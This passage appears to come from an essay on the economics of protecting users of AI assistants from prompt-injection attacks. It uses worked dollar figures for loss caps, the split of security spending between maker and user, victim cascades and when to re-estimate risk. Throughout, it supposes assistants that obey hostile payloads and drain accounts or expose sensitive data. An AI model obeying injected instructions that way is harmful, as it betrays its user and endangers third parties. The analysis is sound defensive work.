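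Limiting the chance of the worst losses deals with most of this objection. The owner sets a maximum yearly chance for each loss on her separate list of life-changing losses. If a permission pushes the chance of any of them above its limit, she restricts that permission, even when the average loss alone wouldn't justify doing so.

The freelancer could cap her chance of losing more than $15,000, three months' income, at 1 in 10,000 per year. Her business account holds $40,000 before she pays her taxes. Without her confirmations, the mean estimate implies about one successful attack in 50 years. If one in 100 successful attacks emptied the account, her chance of losing the $40,000 would be 1 in 5,000 a year, or about 0.6 percent over a 30-year career. The expected loss is only $8 a year, less than the $18 yearly cost of a transfer limit. But the chance is twice her cap, so she should set the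 limit anyway to protect her business.

For the cap, she counts only defences that don't depend on her attention, such as bank limits, so she leaves out her own confirmations.

The cap also changes the exposed person's decision about the mailbox, which on average costs $24 more than it saves. If her old mail contains the address she moved to after leaving a violent partner, she should still get the mailbox, or move those messages somewhere the assistant can't read them. A journalist may accept no chance of exposing a source, in which case the assistant should never have access to the source's name.

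Herley's warning about worst cases applies to the cap too, because an owner can imagine a ruinous outcome for every permission and end up trying to block everything. It helps to list only losses she couldn't recover from and to count only the risk that the assistant adds. If a thief could empty her account just as easily by phoning her, restricting the assistant won't bring the total risk below her cap.

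### What the maker should pay for

A user who expects to lose $2 a year shouldn't spend more than $2 a year to prevent it, which is too little to retrain a model. Across 100 million users, the same illustrative loss comes to $200 million a year. If the assistant's maker could halve that loss for $50 million, users would save $100 million a year.

The maker's problem is also different because one payload can work on millions of identical assistants within days. An average loss of $200 million a year could mean a loss of $2 billion in one year out of ten and none in the others. Gordon and Loeb don't model a single investment that protects many sets of information with correlated risks, so 37 percent of the average loss is a poor limit on the maker's spending.

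Some of the victims, such as the owner's clients and contacts, never chose the assistant. If each victim leads to r new victims on average, and r is below 1, then preventing one initial success prevents

1 ÷ (1 − r) victims

The earlier low-adoption figure of 0.06 for r gives 1.06 victims, and an r of 0.5 would give two. An owner who considers only her own loss ignores every victim after the first. In Lelarge's model of connected computers, people who decide for themselves always invest too little in protection for this reason, and in some cases their incentive to protect themselves falls as more people do so. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes an extension of the Gordon–Loeb model that counts the costs to other organisations and individuals as well as the firm's own.

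The maker can't do its share by asking users to be more careful. One extra five-second confirmation a day takes each user about half an hour a year, worth $15. Across 100 million users that is $1.5 billion, over seven times the entire loss. The maker should therefore ask for confirmation only before actions that could do serious damage. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes a similar point about organisations, citing elaborate review of low-stakes actions as an example of misplaced spending.

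It makes sense for the maker to pay for model training, filters, checks on outgoing links and safe default settings, because it can develop them once for everyone. The user has to make the decisions that depend on her own life, such as which accounts to connect and what loss she could bear. It is doubtful that makers will spend enough, because users bear most of the $200 million, and a maker whose terms limit its liability to a few hundred dollars per person stands to lose mainly its reputation.

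### When to estimate again

Attacks tend to come in bursts, for example after someone discovers a new flaw. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) represents this with a process in which every attack temporarily makes further attacks more likely. In the paper's simulations, spending that responds to recent attacks does better than a fixed plan. The model is for a large organisation that is attacked very often. A person whose assistant reads one or two payloads a year won't notice a burst in her own mailbox, so she has to rely on reports of attacks on other people.

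Confirmed mass theft from users of her product is the clearest reason for a new estimate. Suppose a payload that works half the time reaches the ordinary user at the high rate of 15 a year. Her expected loss for one week is

(15 ÷ 52) × 50% × 50% × $1,000 = $72

That is far more than her middle estimate for a whole year. Switching the assistant off for the week loses her about $29 worth of use, so she should keep it off until the maker fixes the fault.

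Other changes affect her own position:

- **A new permission.** If the ordinary user lets her assistant pay bills and the mean loss rises to $5,000, her expected yearly loss goes from $23 to about $117. Confirming payments is then worth the trouble.
- **A change of model.** An update or a cheaper subscription can change how often the assistant obeys, in either direction.
- **A change in her public profile.** If a newspaper reports that the freelancer has won a large settlement, her yearly chance of a targeted campaign might rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20. Her middle estimate for targeted attacks would then rise from 20 cents to $10, and more if the settlement is in an account the assistant can reach.
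- **A personal conflict.** A divorce, a lawsuit or a warning about a state-backed attack can move someone into the exposed group overnight.
- **A hostile request at the confirmation step.** At the middle rates, mass payloads make the ordinary user's assistant obey about once in 133 years. If she sees it happen, her inputs are probably wrong.

Some news should lead the freelancer to drop a defence. If regulators require banks to refund payments caused by a payload, her mean loss falls, and some checks may no longer be worth her time. Herley recommends retiring security advice that is no longer worthwhile, because people who are given too much end up ignoring all of it.
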